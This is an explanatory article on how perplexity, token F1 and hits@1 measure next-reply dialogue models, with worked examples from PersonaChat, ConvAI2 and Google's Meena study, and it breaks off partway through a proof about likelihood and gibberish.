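# Perplexity, Token F1 and Hits@1 as Measures of Next-Reply Dialogue Models

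## What is scored when a model predicts the next reply

An open-domain dialogue model is a program that holds casual conversation on any subject, with no task to complete. Researchers often test such a model on existing conversations between two people instead of having someone talk to it. They show the model a conversation up to some point and measure how well it predicts what the person said next. Perplexity, token F1 and hits@1 are three such measures. They became standard together through PersonaChat, a dataset of written small talk that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), and through ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition built on the same data.

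### From a conversation to test items

A test item has two parts, the context and the recorded reply. The context is the conversation so far and any text that describes the speaker. The recorded reply is what the person in the dataset said next, which many papers call the gold or ground-truth response. Researchers can make several items from one conversation by cutting it at different points.

In one dialogue from the copy of PersonaChat on Hugging Face, one speaker is given a persona, which is a short description of a character to play. The character likes remodelling homes, hunting and shooting a bow, and has Halloween as a favourite holiday. The partner's opening turn mentions chasing cheetahs to stay in shape. The persona and that turn form the context of the first item, and the recorded reply is "you must be very fast . hunting is one of my favorite hobbies ." (The original text is all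 in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation.) For the second item, the context also includes that reply and the partner's answer, which mentions canning and whittling, so it has three turns. The recorded reply is "i also remodel homes when i am not out bow hunting ." The seventh and last item has a context of thirteen turns.

Each item also comes with a list of 20 candidate replies for ranking tests. According to Hugging Face's *A More Natural PersonaChat*, a version of the data with ordinary capitals and spacing, the recorded reply is always last in the list.

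All seven items come from one side of the conversation. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, used the replies of both speakers as targets. They split each conversation in DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations, after every turn except the last.

### Generative and retrieval models

A retrieval model replies with something a person has already written, so its replies are fluent, but it cannot produce new ones. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) describes a typical design, in which the model turns the context and every reply in a stored collection into lists of numbers, scores the context against each reply, and returns the reply with the highest score. In the PersonaChat experiments, the collection was every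 utterance in the training data.

A generative model writes its reply from scratch, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the context, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of starting the reply, then does the same for each later position. A decoding procedure turns these probabilities into a reply, either by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling) or by searching for a highly probable sequence (beam search).

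The two designs overlap, since a generative model can also rank ready-made replies by computing how probable each one is. *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019), Hugging Face's entry in ConvAI2, trained a single network with two outputs, one that gives next-token probabilities and one that scores a whole candidate reply.

### Why chat has no task-success measure

Checking whether an assistant completed its task is a more direct test than comparing its words with a transcript. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had assistants serve customers played by a language model, then compared the database at the end of each conversation with the state it should have reached. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adopts the same check, calling it final-state evaluation, and acknowledges that the yes-or-no result leaves out efficiency and the quality of the interaction. But an assistant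 can pass with any wording, provided the right records change.

After two strangers chat about hunting and home-made jam, there is no booking or return to check, and no other fact about the world settles whether the chat went well. Serban and colleagues made a similar distinction between goal-driven dialogue systems and non-goal-driven ones. Both have objectives, but typically only goal-driven systems have a well-defined measure of performance linked to completing a task.

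For chat, the obvious alternative is to ask people what they thought of a conversation, but this takes time and money each time a model is revised. ConvAI2 drew 23 entrants, and the organisers invited only the top seven on the automatic scores to the stage where paid workers talked to the models and rated 100 conversations per model. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, say that narrowing the field without automatic scores would have been very difficult. Recorded replies can be reused for free, so researchers adopted them as a proxy for success.

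### One context, many acceptable replies

In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a caller tells an emergency operator that they would like to report a break-in. The recorded reply is "When was this break-in?" The operator could also have asked whether anyone was hurt, whether the burglar had taken anything, or whether the burglar was still in the house, or could have promised to send someone right away. Some of these replies are arguably better than the recorded one. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem, because a context has many acceptable replies but the dataset contains only one of them.

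Gupta and colleagues also compared the recorded reply with other possible replies. They had crowdworkers write four more replies to each of 6,740 DailyDialog contexts and rate a sample covering 100 contexts. The raters judged 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, against 95% of the originals. The sample is small, but on this evidence a reply that differs from the transcript may be almost as likely to be good as the recorded one.

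Sometimes the context does not contain enough information to predict the next reply. In *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, Lee, Lee and Gan (2025) gave five language models a conversation in which one partner says that an airline is offering discount tickets for a honeymoon package, but stops before naming the destination. The models guessed the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. All five fit the conversation, but a test with one recorded destination would count at most one as a match.

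Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017) proposed an explanation for this in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*. They suggested that what a person says next depends on facts outside the transcript, such as their hobbies, and that different facts make different replies natural. If so, telling the model more about the speaker should narrow the range of replies. Researchers can test this roughly with PersonaChat by running a model with and without the persona. One of the retrieval models that Zhang and colleagues trained picked the recorded reply out of 20 candidates 31.8% of the time without the persona and 50.9% with it.

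Most of that gain vanished, however, when the researchers used a reworded persona that shared no content words with the original: the figure fell to 35.4%. So the model may have been matching words more than using facts about the speaker. But the rewording sometimes changed the facts too, because workers could replace a sentence with a related trait of the same person ("I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan"). The experiment cannot separate the loss of shared words from the change of facts. A persona of a few sentences also leaves much of the next reply undetermined. For example, nothing in the hunter's persona suggests that the hunter will hear about the partner's sixth place in a school sprint and then ask about favourite seasons.

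### The PersonaChat and ConvAI2 data

Zhang and colleagues collected PersonaChat on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers first wrote 1,155 personas, each of at least five short sentences about an invented character. Other workers then wrote the reworded versions. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each one a persona that the partner could not see, and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other. Messages could be at most 15 words long, and the software rejected any that copied the persona outright. In an early trial the workers talked about themselves too much, so the researchers added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them.

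The result was 10,907 conversations, all of them first meetings, which affects what a high score can mean. In a sample conversation, one speaker brings up *Game of Thrones*, and the other says they have little time for television. Dinan and colleagues say that a model could imitate this exchange without knowing anything more about the show, because speakers in this data seldom stay on a subject for long.

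The original PersonaChat test set was already public, so the competition's organisers collected a new one with 100 new personas and kept it hidden. Entrants submitted their code, and the organisers ran it.

| Part of the ConvAI2 data | Dialogues | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 17,878 | 131,438 |
| Validation set (public) | 1,000 | 7,801 |
| Hidden test set | 1,015 | 6,634 |

The training figure of 17,878 counts each of 8,939 PersonaChat conversations twice. These are the conversations left after removing the 1,000 validation and 968 original test conversations. ParlAI's *ConvAI2 Competition for NIPS 2018*, the documentation of the software that the organisers used, mentions that they added training examples from the perspective of both speakers. Each conversation therefore appears once as a series of replies by one person and once as a series of replies by the other.

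*The Dialogue Dodecathlon* (2019), which combined ConvAI2 with eleven other dialogue datasets, reports an average of 14.8 turns per ConvAI2 conversation. One speaker's half of those turns gives about seven items, in line with the table. The 6,634 hidden items come from 1,015 conversations between people playing characters from a pool of 100. Items from the same conversation share much of their context, so they are not independent trials, and the margin of error on a score should account for this.

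### The three scores and who can receive them

Perplexity measures how much probability a model gives to each token of the recorded reply, and lower perplexity is better. Token F1 measures how many words the model's own reply has in common with the recorded reply. Hits@1 is the share of items on which a model ranks the recorded reply above every distractor. Distractors are wrong candidates, usually random replies from other conversations. ConvAI2 used 19 distractors per item, for 20 candidates in all, so its metric is called hits@1/20.

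Wolf and colleagues describe these three measures as different tasks on the same data. Perplexity requires token probabilities, so it applies only to generative models. Token F1 requires only a written reply, so it applies to any model that produces one. Hits@1 requires a model to score a reply it did not write. Retrieval models do this by design, and generative models can do it using the probabilities they assign.

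Models often cannot be compared on all three scores. Entrants to ConvAI2 chose which evaluations to submit to, and only five of the 23 received all three. A retrieval model with a good hits@1 and a generative model with a good perplexity may share only token F1, or no score at all.

Scores on different parts of the data are not comparable. The organisers' baseline generative model had a perplexity of 35.07 on the validation set, and the same model had 29.8 on the hidden test set. Scores also depend on which version of the personas is used. The competition leaderboard used the original wording, but the software also offers the data with reworded personas or with none.

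### The context is always the human conversation

For each score, the context for every item is the human conversation so far, not the model's own earlier replies. Suppose a model playing the hunter would have answered the opening line about cheetahs by claiming to be afraid of animals. The second item would still use the transcript, in which the hunter says that hunting is a favourite hobby, instead of the model's reply.

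A next-reply test gives every model the same contexts, so a difference in scores cannot come from one model having steered its conversation somewhere easier. It also needs no human or simulated partner to respond. However, it doesn't show how a model continues a conversation that contains its own earlier replies. When people talked to the ConvAI2 entrants, Dinan and colleagues saw one model call itself a professional runner and then say "i'm not very athletic". People found such contradictions jarring even when they were rare. In a next-reply test, the claim about running would lower the score on at most one item, and the next item would start from a transcript that didn't contain it.

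## Computing perplexity on the recorded reply

To measure perplexity, researchers give the model the context followed by the person's reply, look up the probability it assigned to each token of that reply, and average the results into one number. The model doesn't write a reply of its own.

### From token probabilities to a score

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which documents the testing software lm-eval, explains how to score a piece of text that follows another. For dialogue, the steps are:

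1. Join the context and the recorded reply into one sequence of tokens.
2. Run the model over the sequence to get its next-token probabilities at every position.
3. For each token of the reply, take the probability that the model gave to that token. Ignore the predictions for tokens in the context.
4. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and add the logarithms up.
5. Repeat for every test item, then divide the grand total by the number of reply tokens in the test set.
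6. Change the sign and raise *e* to the result.

As a formula, with N for the number of reply tokens and the sum running over all of them:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | context, earlier tokens of the recorded reply) )

Suppose the recorded reply is "i love dogs ." and a model gives its four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −6.21 and average −1.55, so the perplexity is 4.73. The model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 4.73 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every recorded token a probability of 1, and 50,000 if it spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

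In step 3, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, which is called teacher forcing. Take the hunter's reply from PersonaChat, "i also remodel homes when i am not out bow hunting ." A model might give "wow" a high probability as the first word and "i" a low one. The low probability for "i" raises its perplexity, but the next prediction still follows "i". When the model reaches "hunting", the preceding word is "bow" and the persona mentions shooting a bow, so "hunting" is easy to predict. Teacher forcing also makes the test faster, because all the tokens are known in advance and the model can make every prediction in one pass, whereas writing a reply takes a separate step for each token.

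Step 3 leaves out the context because the context includes the partner's turns, and predicting the partner is a different task. *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2015) instead defines perplexity over all three turns of short exchanges from film scripts. A score computed that way isn't a next-reply perplexity, even if the paper calls it perplexity.

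Many tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) split a text differently depending on whether they receive it whole or in two parts. Tokenizing the context and reply separately may therefore make the model predict a split that it rarely saw in training. The lm-eval software avoids most such cases by moving any space at the end of the context to the start of the reply.

In the ConvAI2 paper, Dinan and colleagues define perplexity as the mean log-probability of the words in a sentence, without negating or exponentiating it. That value can't be above zero, because the logarithm of a probability never is. But the perplexities on the competition's leaderboard range from 16.28 to 66.47, so the organisers evidently used the ordinary definition. The best score, 16.28, corresponds to a mean log-probability of −2.79.

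### Why one recorded reply per context can be enough

The survey of dialogue datasets by Serban and colleagues calls perplexity particularly appealing for dialogue because the next reply can take many forms, though that is also why it seems unfair to score a model on one recorded reply.

The survey borrows two criteria from Schatzmann, Georgila and Young's *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*: whether a model can produce human-like output, and whether it can reproduce the variety of behaviour in the data. According to the survey, a model must do both to get a good perplexity, but it could score well on BLEU, a word-overlap measure from machine translation, without reproducing the variety. A high BLEU score is therefore evidence only of human-like output.

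The survey doesn't prove this, but the proof is short. Imagine that a very large number of people answer the same context. Let p(y) be the share of them who give reply y, and let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. The model's loss on a reply is −log q(y), measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Its average loss over all these people is called the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

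−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the human replies, which measures how varied they are and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the human distribution, which is zero if the model gives every reply exactly the probability that people give it, and positive otherwise. So the average loss is lowest only when the model reproduces the whole human distribution. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, and *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) applies this term to the same loss.

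The recorded reply is a random draw from what people might have said, so the loss on a single item is noisy. Over the thousands of items in a test set, most of the noise averages out, and the mean loss approaches the average cross-entropy.

Suppose people answer a given context with one of ten equally common replies. The table compares three invented models, with the loss computed over the whole reply.

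| Model | Average loss (nats) | Chance of writing the recorded reply | Share of its replies that people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 on each of the ten replies | 2.30 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.91 on one reply, 0.01 on each of the other nine | 4.15 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.05 on each of the ten replies, 0.50 on nonsense | 3.00 | 5% | 50% |

The first two models match the recorded reply equally often, so counting exact matches could not distinguish them, but perplexity does. The second model has a very low loss when the recorded reply is the one it gives the highest probability, but nine times out of ten it isn't, and then its loss is 4.61 nats. The extra 1.85 nats in its average loss is its divergence from the human distribution.

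The third model complicates the survey's claim. Half of what it writes is nonsense, yet its loss is lower than that of the second model, which writes only things that people say. Nonsense raises the loss only by taking probability away from real replies, and losing half of that probability adds only 0.69 nats. A perfect score requires both human-like output and human variety, but we can't tell from a middling score which is missing. A model can produce a lot of output that isn't human-like with only a small increase in loss.

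Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a score that is strictly proper over exact responses cannot ignore how a model divides its probability among responses with the same outcome. Suppose that 90% of people would say "i have two kids" and 10% "i have two children". A model that gives each sentence a probability of 0.5 has the meaning exactly right, but its expected log loss is 0.37 nats above the minimum. Perplexity therefore partly measures how well a model matches the phrasing habits of the people in the dataset.

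Serban and colleagues also tried a cruder measure in their film-script experiments, the share of words for which the model's top guess was wrong. A single word can raise this error rate only slightly, whereas one recorded token with a probability near zero can add a great deal to the loss, and a probability of exactly zero makes perplexity infinite. But the error rate depends only on the model's first choice, so raising the recorded word's probability from 0.01 to 0.3 doesn't change it if another word still has a probability of 0.4.

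### Human variety sets a floor

Even a perfect model cannot reach a perplexity of 1 if people's replies vary, because the loss still includes the entropy of those replies when the divergence is zero. In the example with ten replies, the lowest possible average loss is 2.30 nats per reply. The minimum perplexity would be 10 if each reply were one token long, but 1.58 if each were five tokens long, because the 2.30 nats would be divided by five.

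The perplexity floor for PersonaChat can't be estimated directly from the data, since that would take many replies to each context, so it is hard to say how good a perplexity of 16 is in absolute terms. Comparing two models is easier, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels when one log perplexity is subtracted from the other. The two generative baselines in ConvAI2 had perplexities of 29.8 and 46.0 on the hidden test set. If both scores count the same tokens, the weaker baseline is 0.43 nats per token further from the human distribution.

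The entropy doesn't cancel between datasets. Wolf and colleagues call their perplexity of 16.28 noticeably low for open-domain text. They suggest that part of the reason is repetition in PersonaChat, such as the "Hello, how are you?" at the start of conversations, and material that speakers copied from their personas. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper behind Facebook's BlenderBot, reports that one of its models had a perplexity of 8.32 on a dataset of conversations about feelings and 10.08 on a dataset that mixes several conversational skills. We can't tell from these two numbers whether the model is worse at the second kind of conversation or that kind is less predictable.

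### Tokens, words and bytes

Two models can give a reply the same probability but have different perplexities if they split it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a reply has 8 words, 10 tokens and 40 bytes (a byte stores one ordinary English letter or space), and a model's total loss on it is 30 nats.

| Unit | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Token | exp(30 / 10) | Perplexity of 20.1 |
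| Word | exp(30 / 8) | Perplexity of 42.5 |
| Byte | 30 / (40 × ln 2) | 1.08 bits per byte |

If a second model's tokenizer splits the reply into 15 tokens and the model's total loss is also 30 nats, its perplexity per token is 7.4. The two models predict the reply equally well, even though 7.4 is much lower than the first model's 20.1.

Differences of this kind appear in published results. *CoTK* (2020), a toolkit for testing text generators, lists a perplexity of 19.30 for a version of the language model GPT-2 and 37.04 for a standard Transformer network. An asterisk marks the first number as not comparable because GPT-2 splits the text differently. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* includes a similar warning. On ConvAI2, its model with 90 million parameters scored 11.36 and its model with 2.7 billion scored 8.74, but the small model has a vocabulary of about 55,000 tokens and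 the large one has about 8,000. A smaller vocabulary usually splits text into more tokens, which lowers the perplexity per token, so some of the gap may come from the difference in tokenization.

Anyone who knows the token counts can convert perplexity from one tokenizer to another. Multiplying the logarithm of the perplexity by the number of tokens gives the total loss, and dividing that by the other tokenizer's count gives the logarithm of the new perplexity. *OPT* (2022), Meta's paper on a 175-billion-parameter language model, did this for its dialogue tests and reported every model's perplexity in GPT-2 tokens. BlenderBot has a ConvAI2 perplexity of 10.2 there, against 8.74 in its own paper. If the two papers scored the same model on the same text, BlenderBot's tokenizer must produce about 7% more tokens than GPT-2's. The pre-trained version, which went from 15.70 to 18.9, implies the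 same 7%, so the change of unit probably explains the whole difference. BlenderBot's increase of about 1.5 points is more than twice the 0.6-point gap between BlenderBot and OPT in the converted table.

Another way to compare models is to divide by the number of words. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) recommends this but notes that a small inaccuracy remains. A model can spell a word in several ways, such as "hunting" as one token or as "hunt" plus "ing", but the tokenizer only ever uses one of them. Any probability the model gives to the other spellings is left out, and including it would mean summing over far too many sequences. The result also depends on what counts as a word. PersonaChat puts spaces around punctuation, so a program that splits at spaces counts 12 words in the sentence about bow hunting, where it would count 11 if the sentence were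 written normally.

Older models often worked with whole words and a fixed vocabulary. In their film-script experiments, Serban and colleagues kept the 10,000 most frequent tokens, replaced all others with a single marker for unknown words, and replaced names and numbers with placeholders. Predicting that some rare word comes next is much easier than predicting which one, so a model tested on this text has an advantage over one that must spell every name. According to ParlAI's notes on ConvAI2, the organisers changed the preprocessing of PersonaChat, so perplexities from the original PersonaChat paper aren't comparable with those from the competition.

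Bits per byte avoids choosing between tokenizers, because the number of bytes depends only on the text. It is the total loss in nats, divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits and then by the number of bytes. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, uses it where vocabularies have to differ. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still uses it to compare models on 18,523 held-out documents.

Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte is only partly independent of the tokenizer, though many papers, including *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe it as independent. They consider an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Its bits per byte equal the number of tokens per byte times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two changes don't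 cancel. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Even between two released tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000, the untrained scores differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

The explanation is that a tokenizer has already learned something. It turns common strings of letters into single tokens, so even an even spread over its vocabulary favours common text. Schaeffer and Koyejo go on to prove that no metric can have three desirable properties at once when untrained models make different predictions:

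- only the true distribution gets the best expected score;
- models that make the same predictions get the same score;
- untrained models tie.

Bits per byte has the first two properties. Those are the important ones for comparing dialogue models, because the aim is to find out which complete system, including its tokenizer, assigns more probability to what people said. Bits per byte would be a poor measure of how much of a system's success came from training.

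### Which tokens count, and how to average them

A model's vocabulary usually includes a token that marks the end of a reply, so that the model can stop. Counting this token changes the perplexity. If the model in the earlier example gives the end token a probability of 0.9 after "i love dogs .", including it lowers the perplexity from 4.73 to 3.54.

The end token should be included because, without it, the probability of "i love dogs" also covers every longer reply that begins with those words, such as "i love dogs but my landlord hates them". The probabilities of different replies then add up to more than 1, and the argument about matching the human distribution no longer holds. Serban and colleagues counted end tokens in their film-script data. In their survey, they also mention a variant of perplexity that leaves out end tokens, punctuation and very common words such as "the" to focus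 on content. This variant may be useful for diagnosis, but it isn't comparable with ordinary perplexity.

Perplexity also depends on the averaging method. The formula given earlier pools all the tokens in the test set, so a long reply has more weight than a short one. Hugging Face's perplexity tool instead returns a perplexity for each text and the mean of those perplexities. For example, suppose a test set has two replies, one of 2 tokens with a total loss of 8 nats and one of 10 tokens with a total loss of 20 nats. Pooling gives exp(28/12), or 10.3. The separate perplexities are 54.6 and 7.4, and their mean is 31.0. A third method, averaging the two per-token losses before taking the exponential, gives 20.1.

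The mean of separate perplexities is the most fragile of these, because a single surprising reply of two or three words can dominate it. Pooling is the usual definition and the easiest to convert between units. The formula in the ConvAI2 paper covers one sentence and does not specify how to combine sentences. This did not harm the competition ranking, since every entrant used the organisers' evaluation functions, but it matters when comparing a new result with the old leaderboard.

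### How much of the conversation the model sees

Text is easier to predict when more relevant text comes before it, so perplexity also depends on how many earlier turns the model receives. *An Empirical Study on Context Length for Open-Domain Dialog Generation* (Shen and Lin, 2024) measured this on DailyDialog and PersonaChat. Shen and Lin trained a small Transformer from scratch and fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, each with different limits on the number of turns. Perplexity fell as the limit rose, but little or not at all after about 5 turns on DailyDialog and 9 on PersonaChat.

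When comparing papers on PersonaChat, the difference between a limit of 10 turns and one of 15 should therefore hardly matter, but the difference between 2 and 10 could. Wolf and colleagues typically gave their model the persona and the last three to five turns, fewer than the number at which Shen and Lin's models stopped improving. A different architecture may level off at a different number, so it is unclear whether more turns would have improved their score.

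More context didn't help on every item. When Shen and Lin chose the best number of context turns for each DailyDialog item, perplexity fell by a further 1.09 points for the small Transformer and 0.51 for GPT-2. That choice requires knowing the recorded reply, so a model in use could not make it, and reporting the result as a test score would mean using the answers to select the context.

Software can shorten the context without the user noticing. The Hugging Face tool, for example, truncates any text longer than the model's maximum length. In a dialogue test the reply comes at the end of the text, so it is worth checking that truncation removes old turns rather than part of the reply.

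### Test replies in the training data

A model that has memorised the recorded replies can have a lower perplexity than the variety of human replies would otherwise allow, because it can assign most of its probability to the reply in the dataset instead of spreading it over everything a person might say. PersonaChat's public conversations have been online since 2018, and large language models train on text from the web, so their training data may include these conversations.

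*OPT* raises the suspicion that its model's training data included ConvAI2. The model had no specific training on ConvAI2, yet its perplexity on the public validation set was 10.8, close to BlenderBot's 10.2. A comparable model trained only on Reddit discussions had 18.9. A search of OPT's training data for the first conversation in ConvAI2 found no match, and the model's perplexity on the competition's hidden test set was 10.7.

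The search is weak evidence, since it covered one conversation. The hidden test is much stronger evidence, although the closeness of 10.8 and 10.7 is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because the hidden set seems to be easier. Wolf and colleagues list validation and hidden scores for three generative models from the competition, and all three had perplexities 7% to 15% lower on the hidden set. OPT's was only 1% lower. Perhaps OPT had seen some of the validation data, or perhaps the two sets differ less in difficulty for a model that never trained on PersonaChat. Either way, 10.7 is a fair score, because OPT could not have memorised unpublished replies.

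As another check, the team measured OPT's perplexity on conversations from Multi-Session Chat, a similar dataset that appeared after the web snapshot in OPT's training data. The perplexity was 9.7. Newer models have training data that extends past the release of both datasets, so researchers need a hidden set or newly collected conversations for the same kind of check.

### Models that don't reveal their probabilities

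Perplexity requires the model's probability for each token the person used, even when that probability is very low. Anyone with the model's weights can compute this. But many companies offer their models only through an online interface, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* found in 2024 that popular interfaces often withheld log-probabilities or greatly limited access to them.

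An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens at each position doesn't provide enough information to compute perplexity. The missing probabilities will be those of the surprising tokens, which contribute most to the loss. Each missing probability can be no higher than the lowest one listed at that position, so a researcher can calculate a minimum perplexity but not a maximum.

It is also impractical to estimate the probability by generating many replies and counting how often the recorded one appears. A reply with a total loss of 30 nats, like the 8-word example above, has a probability of about one in ten trillion. Researchers who test a closed model usually have to score the text it writes instead.

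## Judging what a low perplexity shows about a chatbot

A model writes nothing during a perplexity test, so a low score doesn't directly show whether its replies are good. The best evidence that low perplexity and good replies go together comes from Meena, Google's 2020 chatbot. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) compared versions of Meena and found that those with lower perplexity gave more sensible and more specific replies. The result surprised them because earlier research had found that word-overlap measures such as BLEU agreed poorly with human ratings.

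### The Meena study

Meena is a generative model whose best version had 2.6 billion parameters. The team trained it only to predict the next token, using 40 billion words of public conversation from social media.

Crowdworkers judged whether each of the chatbot's replies made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both sensible and specific. A reply that doesn't make sense counts as not specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

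The researchers added the second question because dull replies score well on the first. They built a simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers called 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that was clearly better at conversation. None of the simple program's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

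The team measured SSA in two settings. For the static test, each model replied to 1,477 fixed contexts of one to three turns, some from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots. Five workers labelled each reply. For the interactive test, workers chatted with the model about anything they liked and labelled its replies. Each model had 100 of these conversations, which lasted 14 to 28 turns.

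Individual labels were noisy, especially for specificity, where Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was only 0.30. The averages were much steadier. When the team repeated the tests seven times on the best model, the standard deviation of SSA was 2 percentage points in the static setting and 1 point in the interactive setting.

A straight line fitted the results closely. R², the share of the variation in SSA that the line accounts for, was 0.93 for free conversations and 0.94 for the fixed contexts. These similar values make it unlikely that the team's choice of contexts produced the correlation. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an interactive SSA of 72%. People talking to each other scored 86%, and Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that a model might reach that level through lower perplexity alone.

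### How far the correlation reaches

Every point on the line is a version of Meena. The versions differed in size, training time and some details of design and training, but shared their training data, a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and a decoding procedure. This made their perplexities comparable, which is often not true of models from different teams. Because every point is a version of the same model, the study supports a fairly narrow use of perplexity, which is choosing among such versions.

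Even within the family, it is hard to say how much perplexity itself explains. A small network, or one the team stopped training early, will predict less well and probably converse less well too, so any other measure that improves with size and training might have fitted a line nearly as well. The study gives SSA scores for four other chatbots, including 56% each for Mitsuku and Cleverbot, but not their perplexities, so we don't know whether an unrelated chatbot would fall near Meena's line.

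In one experiment on image models, those with a better likelihood (the image equivalent of a lower perplexity) produced samples that fooled human viewers more often. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) pointed out that all the models in that experiment had been trained to improve likelihood, and that the correlation might disappear with a different set of models. The correlation between perplexity and human ratings found for Meena might also disappear with other models.

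A correlation can also reverse when the test material changes. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a small Transformer to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and tested copies saved after every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths used in training, the correlation between log perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so lower perplexity went with higher accuracy, much as in the Meena study. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

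The reason was overconfidence. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7 has a perplexity of 1.84. A second model that is right 80% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.53, because each mistake adds 4.6 nats to its total loss. Perplexity would therefore favour the less accurate model. Counting digits is very different from small talk, but the experiment clearly shows that a strong correlation within one model family can fail to hold on a different test.

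Adiwardana and colleagues also said they didn't know whether the line continues below a perplexity of 10.2. Because human replies vary, the lowest possible perplexity is above 1, and nobody has shown that it is low enough for the line to reach 86%. Even an SSA of 86% wouldn't mean that a model converses as well as a person in every respect. SSA leaves out empathy and humour, and the researchers thought 28 turns might be too few to explore deeper topics or test long-term memory.

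### One network, several chatbots

Perplexity does not depend on the decoding procedure, so two chatbots can use the same network, with the same perplexity, but give very different replies.

The Meena team asked one network, "Why do you like the ocean?" and generated answers in two ways. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence, gave "Why don't you like the ocean?" as its top answer. Seven of its top ten answers were variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean.", some differing only in punctuation. Random sampling gave the answer "The sea sounds cool and it's really satisfying to swim in." In another sampled answer, the speaker said they had moved to Hawaii and were going to college for marine biology.

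The network gave some probability to both kinds of answer. There are so many ways to tell a story about Hawaii that each one has a tiny probability, while a stock phrase can have a fairly large one. Beam search therefore finds the stock phrase, while sampling usually produces one of the many less probable answers, which together make up most of the distribution.

For the main experiment, the team used a compromise that they call sample-and-rank: the program draws 20 replies at random and returns the one to which the network gives the highest probability. Drawing 20 replies instead of one raised SSA by about 10 points on the fixed contexts. Drawing 400 made the replies less sensible than drawing 20. They then improved the best version of Meena without retraining it:

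| Procedure, all with 20 sampled replies | Interactive SSA |
|---|---|
| Sample from the whole vocabulary | 72% |
| Sample only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, with a higher sampling temperature | 74% |
| Also discard replies that repeat an earlier turn | 79% |

These changes closed half of the 14-point gap between Meena and people, and perplexity, which the team measured on the network itself, stayed at 10.2 throughout. (The final version also had a filter for offensive replies, so the repetition rule may not account for all of the last five points.)

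Perplexity computed from the restricted probabilities in the second row would almost certainly be infinite, because any recorded token outside the top 40 would have a probability of zero, and people do sometimes choose an unlikely word. So a change that improved Meena's conversation would greatly worsen its perplexity if the test used the distribution that Meena actually sampled from.

The repetition rule fixed a fault that a next-reply test could easily miss, because in such a test the model never has to continue from its own replies. In about a third of the conversations with the 72% version, Meena began to repeat itself towards the end. One user who asked about travel kept getting the reply "I'd love to go to Japan", even after accusing Meena of lying.

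### How much gibberish a low perplexity allows

Decoding can't fix every model that has a good perplexity. In the earlier example with ten equally common replies, writing nonsense half the time raised a model's loss by only 0.69 nats. Theis and colleagues use a general argument from van den Oord and Dambre to prove that a model's likelihood can stay nearly unchanged even when almost all its samples are terrible. They made the argument for images, but it also applies to replies.

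Start with a good model that gives reply y the probability p(y), and a useless one that writes gibberish with probabilities q(y). Now build a third model that in effect tosses a coin before each reply and copies one or the other. Its probability for a reply is

m(y) = ½ p(y) + ½ q(y)

Since q(y) can't be negative, m(y) is at least half of p(y). Taking logarithms gives

−log m(y) ≤ −log p(y) + ln 2

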